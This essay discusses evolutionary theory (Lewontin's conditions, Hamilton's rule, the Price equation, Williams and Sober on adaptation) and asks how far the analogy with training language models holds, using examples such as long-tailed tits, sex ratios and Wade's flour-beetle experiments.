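# Evolutionary Arguments about the Design of Minds: Adaptation, Selection and the Limits of the Analogy with Artificial Intelligence

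## Natural selection, fitness and machine training: the basic terms

Evolutionary arguments about the design of minds start from how natural selection shaped animals, including humans, and draw conclusions about what a mind wants or will want. Biologists and philosophers have long used such arguments to explain hunger, fear and altruism. People who think about artificial intelligence also use them, because natural selection is the only process that has indisputably produced minds with motives, and so the only precedent for what engineers might produce by training a machine.

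Some argue that just as humans did not end up wanting to spread their genes, trained AI systems will not end up wanting what their developers trained them for. Others argue that the drive to survive is a product of evolution, so a machine that never evolved will lack it. Still others argue that AI systems will come under natural selection as people copy some of them and abandon others. The first argument assumes that training closely resembles evolution, while the second depends on the two being different. Judging either argument requires a fairly exact understanding of what selection and training do.

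### What natural selection requires

Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs, which tend to have long legs too. Over enough generations, long legs spread through the population. The example is Darwin's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses it to introduce the process.

The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

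- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- Differences in reproduction: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other.

In Lewontin's 1970 wording, parents and offspring share their degree of reproductive success, while in his 1978 restatement they share the trait itself, which is closer to what most people have in mind.

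The three conditions don't require genes or even living things, so theorists have been able to ask whether they also apply to cultural fashions or immune cells, and it is at least sensible to ask whether they apply to software. The conditions are a good guide but not an exact test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects counterexamples in both directions, several of them from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A variant that breeds twice as fast as another spreads even if both leave the same number of offspring. A population can also meet all three conditions without changing, when selection holds several variants in balance.

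Fitness, in the simplest sense, is the number of offspring an individual leaves. Biologists usually mean the expected number, so a wolf is not unfit just because it was struck by lightning. They also usually care about relative fitness, which is success compared with the rest of the population. Health and strength contribute to fitness only insofar as they lead to offspring. An adaptation is a trait that spread because of some effect it had on fitness, not one that merely happens to be useful.

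### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Counting only an animal's own offspring doesn't explain why some animals help others to their own detriment. The British biologist Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, imagined a gene, G, that makes its bearer behave altruistically. G spreads if the behaviour adds copies of G to the population, and the bearer's own welfare matters only insofar as it affects the number of copies. The bearer's relatives are more likely than average to carry G, so helping them can spread the gene even when the helper ends up worse off.

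The condition now goes by the name of Hamilton's rule:

rb > c

Here c is how much reproduction the helper loses, b is how much the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for cousins. Hamilton wrote that an animal that followed the rule would give up its life to save more than two brothers, but not to save fewer.

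In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) turned this into a quantity that belongs to an individual, its inclusive fitness. This is the number of offspring the animal would have without its neighbours' help or harm, plus its own effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by r. If the neighbours' effects were not removed, a chick raised with a neighbour's help would count twice, once for the parent and once for the helper.

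Long-tailed tits, which are small British birds, lose most of their nests, mainly to predators. Some of the failed breeders then help feed another pair's chicks. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, used a long-running field study near Sheffield to estimate the quantities in Hamilton's rule. Their unit was the male recruit, a son that survives to join the breeding population.

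One helper adds about 0.292 recruits to the brood it feeds. Its average relatedness to that brood is only 0.16, so the benefit from these recruits is 0.292 × 0.16 = 0.0467. The father also works less when he has help and survives more often, which adds 0.0012 and brings the total benefit, rb, to 0.0479. Helping cuts the helper's chance of living to the next season by an estimated 0.23, which gives a loss, c, of 0.0287. So rb exceeds c by about two thirds.

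The central estimate supports the rule, but the margin is uncertain. Hatchwell and colleagues did not observe the 0.23 directly, but inferred it by assuming that birds with no relative to help are the same mix of strong and weak individuals as birds that had one. At the bottom of the 95% interval for the extra recruits, the benefit falls to about 0.019, which is below the cost. The estimate also comes from only one species and relies on a fairly long series of multiplications.

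Inclusive fitness credits offspring to whichever animal caused them, which only works if the effects of different animals can be added together. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, grants the critics that in real populations these effects probably never add up exactly. He defends inclusive fitness as a good approximation when selection is weak, and Hamilton thought weak selection had built complex adaptations.

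### Evolutionary reasons and proximate motives

Hamilton wrote in his 1964 abstract that organisms should evolve so that each one "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The word "appears" matters, and the tits illustrate why.

Helping at other birds' nests evolved in long-tailed tits because it spread the helpers' genes through their relatives. The birds recognise kin by calls they learn while growing up, and they prefer to help at the nests of kin when they have a choice. They can do this without any notion of relatedness or genes. A substantial share of helpers feed unrelated chicks and gain no reproductive benefit, either through their own offspring or through those of relatives. Hatchwell and colleagues think this behaviour persisted under selection because helping brings large benefits with little harm to the helper, so a rough decision rule was good enough.

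The biologist Ernst Mayr gave this distinction its standard form in 1961. Proximate explanations describe how a trait works in the living animal, and ultimate explanations describe why the animal's lineage evolved it. Mayr's example was a warbler that set off south from New Hampshire one August night. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* recounts his view that the bird migrates because ancestors that migrated reproduced successfully, and that it need not have reproduction, or anything else, as its goal.

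The word "ultimate" has caused confusion ever since. *More on how and why*, a reply in a debate about Mayr's terms, points out that even two defenders of "ultimate causation" disagreed about whether it includes traits that spread by chance. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, notes that Mayr himself later preferred "evolutionary", which is clearer. Nesse also describes the finer division that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen made in 1963. Proximate explanation covers a trait's mechanism and its development in the individual, and evolutionary explanation covers its history and its effect on fitness.

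An organism's motives, meaning what it wants or responds to, are only one part of the proximate explanation of its traits. Fever, Nesse's example, has an evolutionary explanation (it gave some advantage in selection) and a proximate one (mechanisms detect the relevant cues and raise body temperature), but it involves no motive.

The two kinds of explanation can both be true of the same behaviour. A father may feed his daughter because he loves her, and fathers may love their daughters because ancestors who loved their children left more descendants. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, argue that a proper understanding of behaviour needs both. It is a mistake to infer one from the other, as in concluding that the father's love is really a concern for his genes.

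### The Price equation

The American George Price, a chemist and science journalist before he turned to evolutionary theory, found a compact way of writing down what selection does to a population in one generation:

mean w × Δ(mean z) = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The symbols are these:

- z is the value of some trait in an individual, such as leg length, and Δ(mean z) is the change in the population's average from parents to offspring.
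- w is an individual's fitness, its number of offspring, and mean w is the average of that.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. This is the selection term.
- E(wΔz) is the average, over parents, of fitness multiplied by the difference between a parent and its offspring. This is the transmission term, and it is zero when offspring copy their parents perfectly.

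Take a population with two types in equal numbers. Type A leaves three offspring each and type B leaves one. Let z be 1 for A and 0 for B, so that mean z is simply the share of A, which starts at 0.5. Mean fitness is 2. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of the two averages: 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Inheritance is perfect, so the transmission term is zero. Dividing 0.5 by the mean fitness of 2 gives a change of 0.25, and A goes from 50% to 75%. (Counting heads gives the same answer: 100 of each type leave 300 and 100 offspring.)

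A second generation of selection raises A from 75% to 90%. The increase is smaller, although the fitnesses are the same, because less variation is left for selection to act on.

If a third of A's offspring in the first generation turn out as type B, with nothing else changed, the transmission term becomes −0.5 and cancels the selection term. Of the 400 offspring, 200 are A, the same proportion as among the parents, so the population has not evolved even though selection was as strong as before.

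The Price equation is true by definition, and so is the most general form of Hamilton's rule, which biologists derive from it by splitting the selection term into an rb part and a −c part. Birch compares the rule to the statement that a candidate wins the American presidency by winning more than 269 electoral votes, which is true and useful for organizing information but doesn't help predict who will win. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts that the Price equation makes no predictions either, and values it as a definition of selection general enough to apply outside biology. The equation also doesn't identify causes. A positive covariance shows that a trait was associated with reproductive success, but the trait may not have caused that success.

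### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. There are often many billions of weights, and the symbol θ stands for all of them together. Engineers fix the structure of the calculation in advance and start the weights at random values, so the output is gibberish at first. Training consists of changing the weights.

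In the first and longest stage of training, the network learns to predict text. It takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The error, called the loss, L, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next in the text. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives zero.

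Calculus then yields the gradient of the loss, ∇L, which records for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If a single weight θ is 5 and the loss is (θ − 3)², the gradient is 4. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves the weight to 4.6, and the loss drops from 4 to 2.56. Real training uses refinements of this rule and repeats the step many times on batches of text, updating all the weights at once.

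The trained network predicts text well but is not yet a useful assistant. Given a question, it may produce another question, because that is often what comes next on a web page. Developers therefore fine-tune the network by continuing the same procedure on a smaller collection of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the network produces its own answers or works through tasks, and each result gets a score, called the reward. The scorer may be a second network that developers trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. In a simple version, the loss becomes −(R − b) log p, where R is the reward for an answer, b is the average reward and p is the probability the network gave to that answer. The update is the same as before, and it makes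 answers that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

Unlike text prediction, training with reward gives the network a score instead of a correct text to copy. Reward can therefore strengthen a behaviour only after the network has produced it in its own attempts.

At every stage, training adjusts the network's weights using either its error in predicting text or a score for its own output. This score, the reward, is a number the training program uses to set the direction and size of an adjustment. Training does not guarantee that the network wants the reward, or that it wants anything. It also changes a single network in small steps, with no parents or offspring, so "selection" is at best a loose description of the process.

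### Reward, motive and process

Arguments that pass from evolution to AI tend to run together three things that need separate answers.

Natural selection among the tits rewards copies of the helpers' genes in the next generation, while the training of a language model rewards accurate prediction or a high score. We learn what a process rewards by examining it, and the result can surprise even the people in charge. For example, if developers mean to reward true answers but their raters prefer confident ones, the training rewards confidence.

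Studying the process that produced a mind is not enough to establish what that mind wants. People had to watch the birds to learn that they rely on learned calls and that many of them end up feeding strangers' chicks. Nobody could have worked out either fact just from knowing that helping relatives spreads the helper's genes.

Natural selection gave animals a fear of death. Perhaps only selection does this, or perhaps any process that produces capable agents tends to. We cannot tell which from animals alone, because selection produced all of them.

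## George Williams on when a benefit counts as an adaptation

A trait usually has many effects, and more than one of them may be useful. Identifying what a trait is an adaptation for means separating the effect that made it spread from the effects that merely came with it. The American biologist George Williams proposed a standard for doing this in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). The standard is still in use, though some of the conclusions he drew with it have not lasted.

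Biologists of the time often explained traits by their benefit to the species. Richard Dawkins's foreword to Williams's book, republished in *Foxes In The Snow* (The Poetry Of Reality Team, 2025), lists typical examples: animals die of old age to make room for the young, territories keep the population from growing too large, and predators hunt prudently to avoid running out of prey. Dawkins admits that he made such mistakes as an undergraduate.

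### An onerous concept

Williams called adaptation a "special and onerous concept" that biologists should use only where they have to. *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, the closing chapter of Williams (1966), gives the working rules. Biologists should call an effect the function of a trait only after showing that it comes from design and not from chance or physics, and showing that the effect is beneficial is not enough.

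Williams used "design" to mean that the parts of a trait fit some task too closely for luck to explain. His model was the theologian William Paley's description of the eye, which has transparent lenses, a black membrane behind them at exactly the distance where an image forms, and a large nerve running from the membrane to the brain. Williams kept Paley's test but attributed the design to natural selection, where Paley had attributed it to God.

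A fox that walks to a henhouse after heavy snow has a hard first trip. On later trips it follows its own track, which saves energy and might save its life in a bad winter. Williams called the path a fortuitous benefit. The fox's feet are not an adaptation for making paths, because their structure makes sense as equipment for walking and running, and any heavy animal that walks through snow will flatten it.

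Flying fish are a starker example. A fish that glides over the waves has to get back into the water or die, so falling is extremely good for it. But Sober and Wilson point out in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* that fish with mass never competed with weightless ones, so no selection took place.

Earthworms improve the soil they live in, which benefits plants and other animals. If the worm's gut has the structure we would expect of an organ that extracts food for the worm, feeding the worm is its function and better soil is a by-product. To argue otherwise, a biologist would need to find a feature of the gut that helps the soil and that the worm's own nutrition can't explain.

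In Williams's deer example, selection over a long period has made deer fast because fast deer escape from bears. The herd benefits too, since it loses few members. Williams called it a herd of fleet deer and also a fleet herd, but its low death rate is only the combined effect of each deer saving itself. In a real group adaptation, Williams said, some deer with sharp senses would stand guard and the fastest would lure bears away from the rest. This division of labour would be evidence that selection had organised the herd as a unit, whereas deer simply running for their lives are not.

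From such cases Williams concluded that a biologist should attribute an adaptation to no higher level of organisation than the facts require. Sober and Wilson, who disagree with Williams about how important group selection is, accept what they call Williams' Principle, that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. They add that such selection is not enough to produce an adaptation at that level. Suppose that groups with more altruists do better, but that selfish individuals do so much better within every group that altruism dies out. Group selection occurred in this population, but universal selfishness is not a group adaptation, because it evolved in spite of group selection.

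Calling a trait an adaptation is therefore a claim about its history. Under Sober's later formal definition, a trait is an adaptation for a task only if it spread because it helped perform that task.

Williams's pearlfish example shows how easily a trait's present uses can differ from the uses it evolved for. These slender fish shelter in the breathing organs of sea cucumbers, where they are safe from predators and from daylight, which seems to harm them. Williams heard a group of biologists discuss the fish and conclude that the habit had a dual function. He thought this naive. Nearly all fish need to avoid predators and very few suffer from light, so the ancestors of pearlfish presumably began hiding to escape predators. Once they lived in hiding, they lost the pigment that had protected them from light, and only then needed the dark. Williams inferred this sequence from what other fish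 are like and had no direct record of it.

### The gene as the unit of selection

Williams thought selection at the lowest level, which for him was the gene, was nearly always enough to explain an adaptation. He argued that selection produces a complicated organ by adding one improvement to another over a great many generations, and that this can work only if the things that differ in success persist long enough.

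Socrates's death destroyed his body and his genotype, the particular combination of genes he carried. Having many children would not have preserved the genotype, since each child would have inherited a random half of his genes, combined with half of the mother's. After ten generations, a descendant has on average about a thousandth of an ancestor's genes through any one line of descent. But individual genes can be passed on intact, and people alive today may still carry some of his.

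Because copying is imperfect, Williams defined a gene, for evolutionary purposes, as any hereditary information for which the selection bias, favourable or unfavourable, is several or many times its rate of internal change. If a variant raises its bearers' reproduction by 1% and mutates once in 100,000 copyings, the bias is a thousand times the mutation rate, so the variant can spread long before errors erase it. A whole human genotype breaks up in every generation, and no advantage is large enough to make up for that.

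The argument shows that genes are what persist through selection. It doesn't settle whether selection also acts on genes, a question Sober and Lewontin pressed in a 1982 paper on genic selection. Their example was sickle-cell anaemia. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant survive better than people with none, who are vulnerable to malaria, and better than people with two, who get the anaemia. Survival therefore depends on the pair of gene copies a person carries. One can always calculate an average fitness for the variant, but that average depends on how often the variant is paired with a second copy of itself.

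This is a fair objection to the stronger reading of Williams, but it does little to weaken his main use of the idea, which was to require anyone proposing an adaptation to explain how the genes behind it would become more common. In his 1992 book *Natural Selection*, he made his own distinction between information, which can last indefinitely, and the material bodies that carry it.

### The "goal" of an adaptation and economical design

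Williams freely used the language of purpose. In the closing chapter, he wrote that adaptations in individuals have "only one ultimate goal", which is to perpetuate the genes responsible for them as much as possible, and he equated this goal with Hamilton's inclusive fitness. He also described a parasitic worm as organised for survival in the intestines of horses.

In these passages, "goal" means what selection shaped a mechanism to do, whether the mechanism is an egg duct or a courtship display. It does not refer to the animal's intentions. Williams called the study of such functions teleonomy, a word the biologist Colin Pittendrigh had coined to keep Aristotle's talk of purposes while replacing his final causes with natural selection.

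One of Williams's principles for this new science was that the stimuli that trigger a response may reveal nothing about its function. Pittendrigh's fruit flies, for example, time some of their activities by daylight. What matters to the flies is humidity, but they can anticipate it better from light than from humidity itself. Similarly, plants use day length to prepare for winter because a few days' measurement of day length predicts the temperature two months ahead better than a few days' measurement of temperature does.

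A cue of this kind works only while it goes together with the thing that matters. Williams gave two examples of what happens when it stops:

- Early humans had an instinct to choose the sweetest fruit available, which led them to ripe and nutritious fruit and away from green or rotten fruit. Many people today, Williams observed, follow that instinct to sweets and eat more of them than of fruit.
- A female stickleback, a small fish, normally does well to accept the most active and most red-bellied of her suitors. Offered artificial models, she prefers grotesquely exaggerated ones to those with normal colour and proportions.

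He described both preferences as economical adaptations. A rule such as "take the sweetest" has no upper limit. A more elaborate rule, one that tracked nutrition directly or stopped at the sweetness of a ripe fig, would have taken more resources to build and run. It would also have led to much the same choices as long as nothing sweeter than fruit was available. Selection cannot favour the more elaborate rule for benefits that appear only in circumstances that never arise.

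The stickleback example is based on experiments, and Williams cites the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's work on such exaggerated stimuli. The candy example is a two-sentence aside, with no data on ancestral diets or taste preferences. It is plausible, and people have long used it in arguments about AI, but Williams used it only to illustrate economy in design.

### Parsimony against group selection

In the book, Williams argued mainly against group selection, the idea that traits evolve because groups that have them outlast or outgrow groups that don't. Its best-known defender, the British zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards, held that animals limit their own breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food. But an animal that breeds without restraint shares the food that the others have saved. It leaves more offspring, which inherit its lack of restraint, so the restrained type declines within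 the group even while the group is doing well.

Groups would have to die out or send out colonists quickly enough to outweigh this decline. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an edited version on Read the Sequences of a 2007 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, states the condition as C/B < F_ST. This is Hamilton's rule with the average relatedness of neighbours, F_ST, in place of r. The essay also reports a simulation in which altruism reduced fitness by 3%, groups of pure altruists were twice as fit as selfish groups, each group had 25 members, and migrants from other groups replaced a fifth of those who died. Altruists and selfish individuals coexisted under these conditions, but the altruists disappeared when the group size rose to 50 or the fitness reduction to 6%. This is only one model, but it shows that fairly small changes in conditions can eliminate altruism.

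Williams often argued more simply that if selection among individuals can explain a trait, there is no reason to bring in selection among groups. Musk oxen under attack by wolves form a ring with the calves inside, which looks like organised defence. Williams suggested that each ox either runs or stands its ground depending on how large the threat is relative to its own size. Wolves that frighten a calf don't frighten a bull, so the bulls end up on the outside without any plan for the herd.

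Sober criticized this reasoning in a 1990 essay, *Let's Razor Ockham's Razor*. The simpler account is more likely to be true only if the conditions that group selection needs are rare in nature, and that is a factual claim that simplicity can't establish. Where those conditions do hold, a biologist who always stops at the lowest sufficient level will miss group selection.

The objection holds against parsimony as a guide to truth, but Williams also defended parsimony as a way of finding errors. He compared the theory of selection with John Dalton's atomic theory. All six of Dalton's postulates were wrong or inaccurate, but they were exact enough for chemists to discover where they failed. Williams wanted biologists to apply gene selection just as uncompromisingly and see where it gave implausible answers. On this view, biologists use the rule about levels to decide which hypothesis to try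 first. Williams was more confident than that in practice, since he believed that the attempt to apply gene selection "can almost always be successful".

### The evidence from sex ratios

The proportion of males among offspring gave Williams something better than parsimony, because the two kinds of selection predict different numbers.

A group that needs to grow fast should produce mostly daughters, since a few males can fertilise many females. Selection among individuals leads elsewhere, for a reason that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher had given in 1930. Imagine a population with 100 males and 900 females that produces 1,800 young. Each female has two young on average, and each male fathers eighteen. A mother who bears a son can therefore expect nine times as many grandchildren from him as from a daughter, and genes for having sons will spread until the sexes are about equal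 in number. (Strictly, parents should end up spending equal amounts on sons and daughters.)

Williams looked at the species with good data, including humans, fruit flies and farm animals, and found sex ratios close to one to one. He concluded that there was no convincing evidence of sex ratios that served the group, and listed the problem as solved in his closing chapter. This was a good test because a strong excess of females would have counted against him.

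Within a year, Hamilton's *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967) reported the excess, listing insects and mites that produce far more daughters than sons. In many of these species, a few mothers lay their eggs in one place, such as the body of a host insect. The young mate there, and the fertilised daughters leave to lay elsewhere. Hamilton calculated that if n mothers share a patch, the best proportion of sons for a mother to produce is (n − 1)/2n. That is 25% for two mothers and 45% for ten, and it approaches Fisher's 50% as n grows. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

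An invented example shows why the excess bears on group selection. Two mothers share each patch, and each has ten young. An "even" mother has five sons and five daughters, and a "biased" mother has one son and nine daughters. Every daughter mates in the patch and later has ten young of her own. A mother's score is the number of grandchildren she has through her daughters plus the number she has through her sons.

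| Mothers in the patch | Score of an even mother | Score of a biased mother |
|---|---|---|
| Two even | 100 | – |
| One of each | 167 | 113 |
| Two biased | – | 180 |

The fourteen daughters in the mixed patch have 140 young. The even mother gets 50 grandchildren through her daughters and about 117 through her sons, who are five of the six males. That is far more than the biased mother in the same patch gets. But patches with two biased mothers produce so many more young that the bias spreads in the population as a whole.

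Whether this is group selection depends on which comparison one makes. A mother scores higher with the biased ratio whoever her neighbour is (113 against 100 beside an even mother, 180 against 167 beside a biased one), so one can say that each mother is doing the best for herself. Hamilton's calculation took roughly this form. The ecologist Robert Colwell argued in 1981 that group selection is still at work, because the bias loses inside any mixed patch and can spread only because of the difference between patches.

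Williams came to agree. In *Natural Selection* he accepted that selection within such groups favours males and that only selection among the groups can favour the excess of females. By his 1966 test, group selection therefore does occur, at least in species with this unusual way of life. This did not affect his finding for humans and farm animals.

The biologists who carry on Williams's emphasis on the individual have also changed their position. Sober and Wilson name Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen among those who accept that group selection is coherent and happens in nature. Both sides apply the Price equation to groups instead of individuals, so that the covariance term measures selection among groups and the transmission term includes selection within them. They also agree that altruism has the higher inclusive fitness exactly when group selection is stronger than individual selection.

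They still disagree about what to call an individual adaptation. Gardner and Grafen regard the individual as a unit of adaptation whatever the mix of individual and group selection, because individuals maximise their inclusive fitness in every case. Sober and Wilson reply that this violates Williams' Principle, because it would count altruism as an individual adaptation even in a population where all the selection was among groups.

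In *George Christopher Williams*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Stearns (2011) credits Williams with showing that selection acts "much more effectively" on genes and individuals than on groups or species. This claim about degree has held up better than the near-total rejection of group selection in Williams's 1966 book.

### Gould and Lewontin's attack on adaptationism

In 1979 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They used "spandrels" to mean the tapering triangular spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. The spaces are a by-product of the arches, and the artists who decorated St Mark's in Venice made use of them. Each one holds a mosaic that fits so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted the triangles for the sake of the mosaics.

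Gould and Lewontin accused other biologists of dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing a use for each. When one story fails, they said, biologists look for another instead of asking whether the trait has a use at all. A trait may exist because it grows along with another trait, because development allows few alternatives, or because a variant spread by chance. A plausible story about a trait's use doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

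Dawkins replies in the foreword that Williams had said all this thirteen years earlier. The fox's track is an example of what was later called a spandrel, and a biologist who follows Williams has to rule out by-products before claiming an adaptation. Dawkins is right about this standard. Williams also named features of the human body that have no functional explanation, such as the inverted retina and the crossing of the airway with the food passage, and attributed them to history.

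But Gould and Lewontin were criticising what biologists did, and the strict rule in Williams's famous book doesn't prove that biologists followed it. Williams also conceded that there was no agreed method for applying his standard. He had assumed, "as is customary", that an investigator can recognise functional design intuitively and persuade others of it, and he expected the field to need formal criteria before long. Intuition is good enough for judging an eye, but nobody can lay out the parts of a behaviour or a motive and see how they fit, so relying on intuition there leaves plenty of room for the stories that Gould and Lewontin objected to.

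### Wishful predictions and Wade's beetles

Williams wondered why so many capable biologists had believed in adaptations for the good of the species, and he thought part of the reason was that they wanted to find a moral order in nature. People admire those who sacrifice themselves for a cause, and nature would be easier to accept if other animals did the same. He noticed that an earlier generation had seen bloody struggle when a mountain lion killed a deer, while his contemporaries saw the same painful death as a kindness that saved deer from starving.

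Yudkowsky turned this into a general warning about prediction. He argued that biologists who expected foxes to limit their breeding had started from an outcome they liked and then looked for a way selection might produce it. In his view, if they had asked neutrally what selection for small populations would produce, they would have thought of uglier answers first. As proof he cited an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who selected insect populations for small numbers. According to Yudkowsky, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", and the insects did not restrain their breeding.

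The experiment is real, and the notes in Read the Sequences give the right source. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) selected whole populations of flour beetles every 37 days by their number of adults, favouring large populations in one set of lines and small ones in another. A control series showed what selection within populations would do by itself. The lines selected for small size did end up with far fewer adults than the controls.

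Wade then measured traits that ought to affect population size, including fecundity, speed of development and cannibalism. On average, the low lines did at least as well as the controls on every trait he measured, and their adults ate eggs and larvae at a lower rate than control adults. He called this unexpected, since populations with these traits should have been large. He found the explanation by examining the low populations individually, which differed significantly from each other on five of nine traits. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs.

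Cannibalism evolved in only some of the populations, but Yudkowsky presents it as the general result. The 1976 paper reports no preference for eating female larvae. Lower fecundity is also much closer to the restraint Wynne-Edwards had hoped for than Yudkowsky's retelling suggests, although Wade's results give no reason to think the beetles were limiting their reproduction in response to crowding or hunger.

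Group selection worked in this experiment, which makes it an odd choice for a story about the defeat of group selection. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, an account by an advocate, says that Wade's student Charles Goodnight reviewed the laboratory experiments and found group selection effective in every one. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* describes at least one failure, in which six rounds of selection for larger or smaller populations produced no evolutionary response in either direction. In all these experiments, a person decided which groups would found the next generation, so the results show that populations can respond to group selection but are little evidence of how often group selection occurs in nature.

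Yudkowsky's warning still holds after the correction, in a slightly different form. Wade selected for smaller populations, which several different changes in the beetles could produce. Someone who predicted either universal cannibalism or universal restraint would have been wrong about most of the traits involved.

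## Elliott Sober on selection for a trait and selection of a trait

Williams asked biologists to separate the effect that made a trait spread from the effects that merely came with it, but left them to tell these apart largely by intuition. Elliott Sober, an American philosopher of biology who also disputed Williams's appeal to parsimony, defined the difference exactly in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). The distinction is between a cause and a correlation, and Sober illustrated it with a child's toy.

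### The sorting toy

The toy is a closed container with several horizontal discs inside, one above another. Each disc has holes, which get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, says that the largest balls inside are red, the medium-sized ones yellow and the smallest green. A child turns the toy upside down and shakes it, which gathers all the balls at one end, then turns it upright and shakes it again. The red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom.

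If reaching the bottom counts as success, the green balls and the small balls have both succeeded, since they are the same balls. But they got through the holes because they were small. A small red ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large green one would have stayed at the top. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls and *of* small balls, but selection *for* small size only.

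The toy never held a small red ball, so the final arrangement of the balls can't show whether one would have dropped. We know it would have, because a ball drops if it fits the hole and its colour doesn't affect whether it fits. Nothing in the toy has to detect size or colour for this to be true.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (the Yiddish phrase means roughly an old wives' tale), defines the two terms for any trait T:

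- There is selection of T when individuals with T are fitter, on average, than individuals without it.
- There is selection for T when having T causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives to T found in the population.

The word "cause" appears only in the second definition. In terms of the Price equation, selection of T is a positive covariance between fitness and having T.

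The two phrases also differ in whether one description can replace another that applies to the same objects. If all the small balls are green and all the green balls are small, then whatever is true about the selection of small balls is true about the selection of green balls. But there can be selection for smallness and none for greenness, even though the small balls and the green balls are the same balls.

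The toy misleadingly suggests that selection has to filter something out. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) gives the example of a few birds that arrive on an island with plenty of food. One pair digests food twice as fast as the others and so has more time to breed. Its genes spread faster than the others', but every bird survives and leaves offspring, so for many generations selection filters nothing out. In place of the toy, Luque proposes a computer game in which the number of blue balls triples each generation and the number of red balls doubles. If the game starts with one of each, there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones by the sixth generation, so the blue share has risen from 50% to 88% without any ball disappearing.

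This is a fair complaint about the toy, in which balls get stuck but never multiply. It doesn't apply to Sober's definitions, because they don't mention elimination. Fast digestion causes the island birds to have more young, so there is selection for fast digestion.

### Hearts that pump and thump

Sober's biological example is a population in which some organisms have hearts and others don't. Every heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Some generations later, all the organisms have hearts. Selection of organisms that pump blood was also selection of organisms that thump, because they were the same organisms. Presumably there was selection for pumping but not for thumping.

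Some invented survival rates show what this means:

| | Makes the noise | Makes no noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps blood | 80% | 80% |
| Doesn't pump blood | 20% | 20% |

The population contains only the organisms in the top left and the bottom right. Among these, the survival rate is 60 percentage points higher for organisms whose hearts pump and thump than for those whose hearts do neither. The other two combinations separate the effects of pumping and thumping. Silencing a working heart does not change the survival rate, while stopping the pumping but keeping the noise lowers it by 60 percentage points.

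Biologists were familiar with such cases long before Sober. A single gene often has two effects on the body. Biologists call this pleiotropy, and selection for the helpful effect can spread a useless or harmful one. Two genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so selection for one can also spread the other. This is called genetic hitchhiking.

There can also be selection for a trait without any type becoming more common. In another of Sober's cases, type A is more vulnerable to disease and type B is more vulnerable to predators, but the two dangers balance, so both types survive equally well. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler defends Sober's verdict that a good deal of selection occurs here. There is selection for resisting disease and for resisting predators, but no selection of either type, since neither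 is fitter overall.

Jeler's real example comes from the biologist Ulrika Candolin's 2004 laboratory study of a water boatman, an insect whose males disrupt each other's attempts to mate. When males competed, a large body helped a male to mate, but a large claw-like segment on the front legs hindered him. Large males tended to have large segments, so the two effects cancelled, and males with large segments mated about as often as males with small ones. Candolin separated the effects statistically by estimating how mating success varied with each trait while the other was held constant. This method can identify what there is selection for without altering the insects, though it can go wrong if an unmeasured third trait is causing the differences in mating success.

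The same study also raises a problem for Sober's definition. Females preferred males with large leg segments, but large segments put males at a disadvantage against rivals. If the two effects were equal, large segments would make no overall difference to mating success, and it would be unclear whether they "cause" greater success. Jeler suggests counting a trait as a cause if it contributes to success along some route, even if its effect along another route cancels that contribution. This seems a reasonable fix, but it means there can be selection for and against the same trait at the same time.

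### Adaptation as a claim about history

Sober defined adaptation in terms of selection for. A trait T is now an adaptation for doing X in a population if and only if two things are true:

- T evolved in that population's lineage because there was selection for T.
- There was selection for T because having T caused its bearers to do X.

If the account of the heart above is right, the heart is an adaptation for pumping blood but not for thumping, because the noise played no part in its spread.

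Both conditions are about the past, so an adaptation can be useless now. Many agricultural pests evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT because resistant insects survived spraying. Their resistance is still an adaptation for surviving DDT, even in fields that nobody sprays any more.

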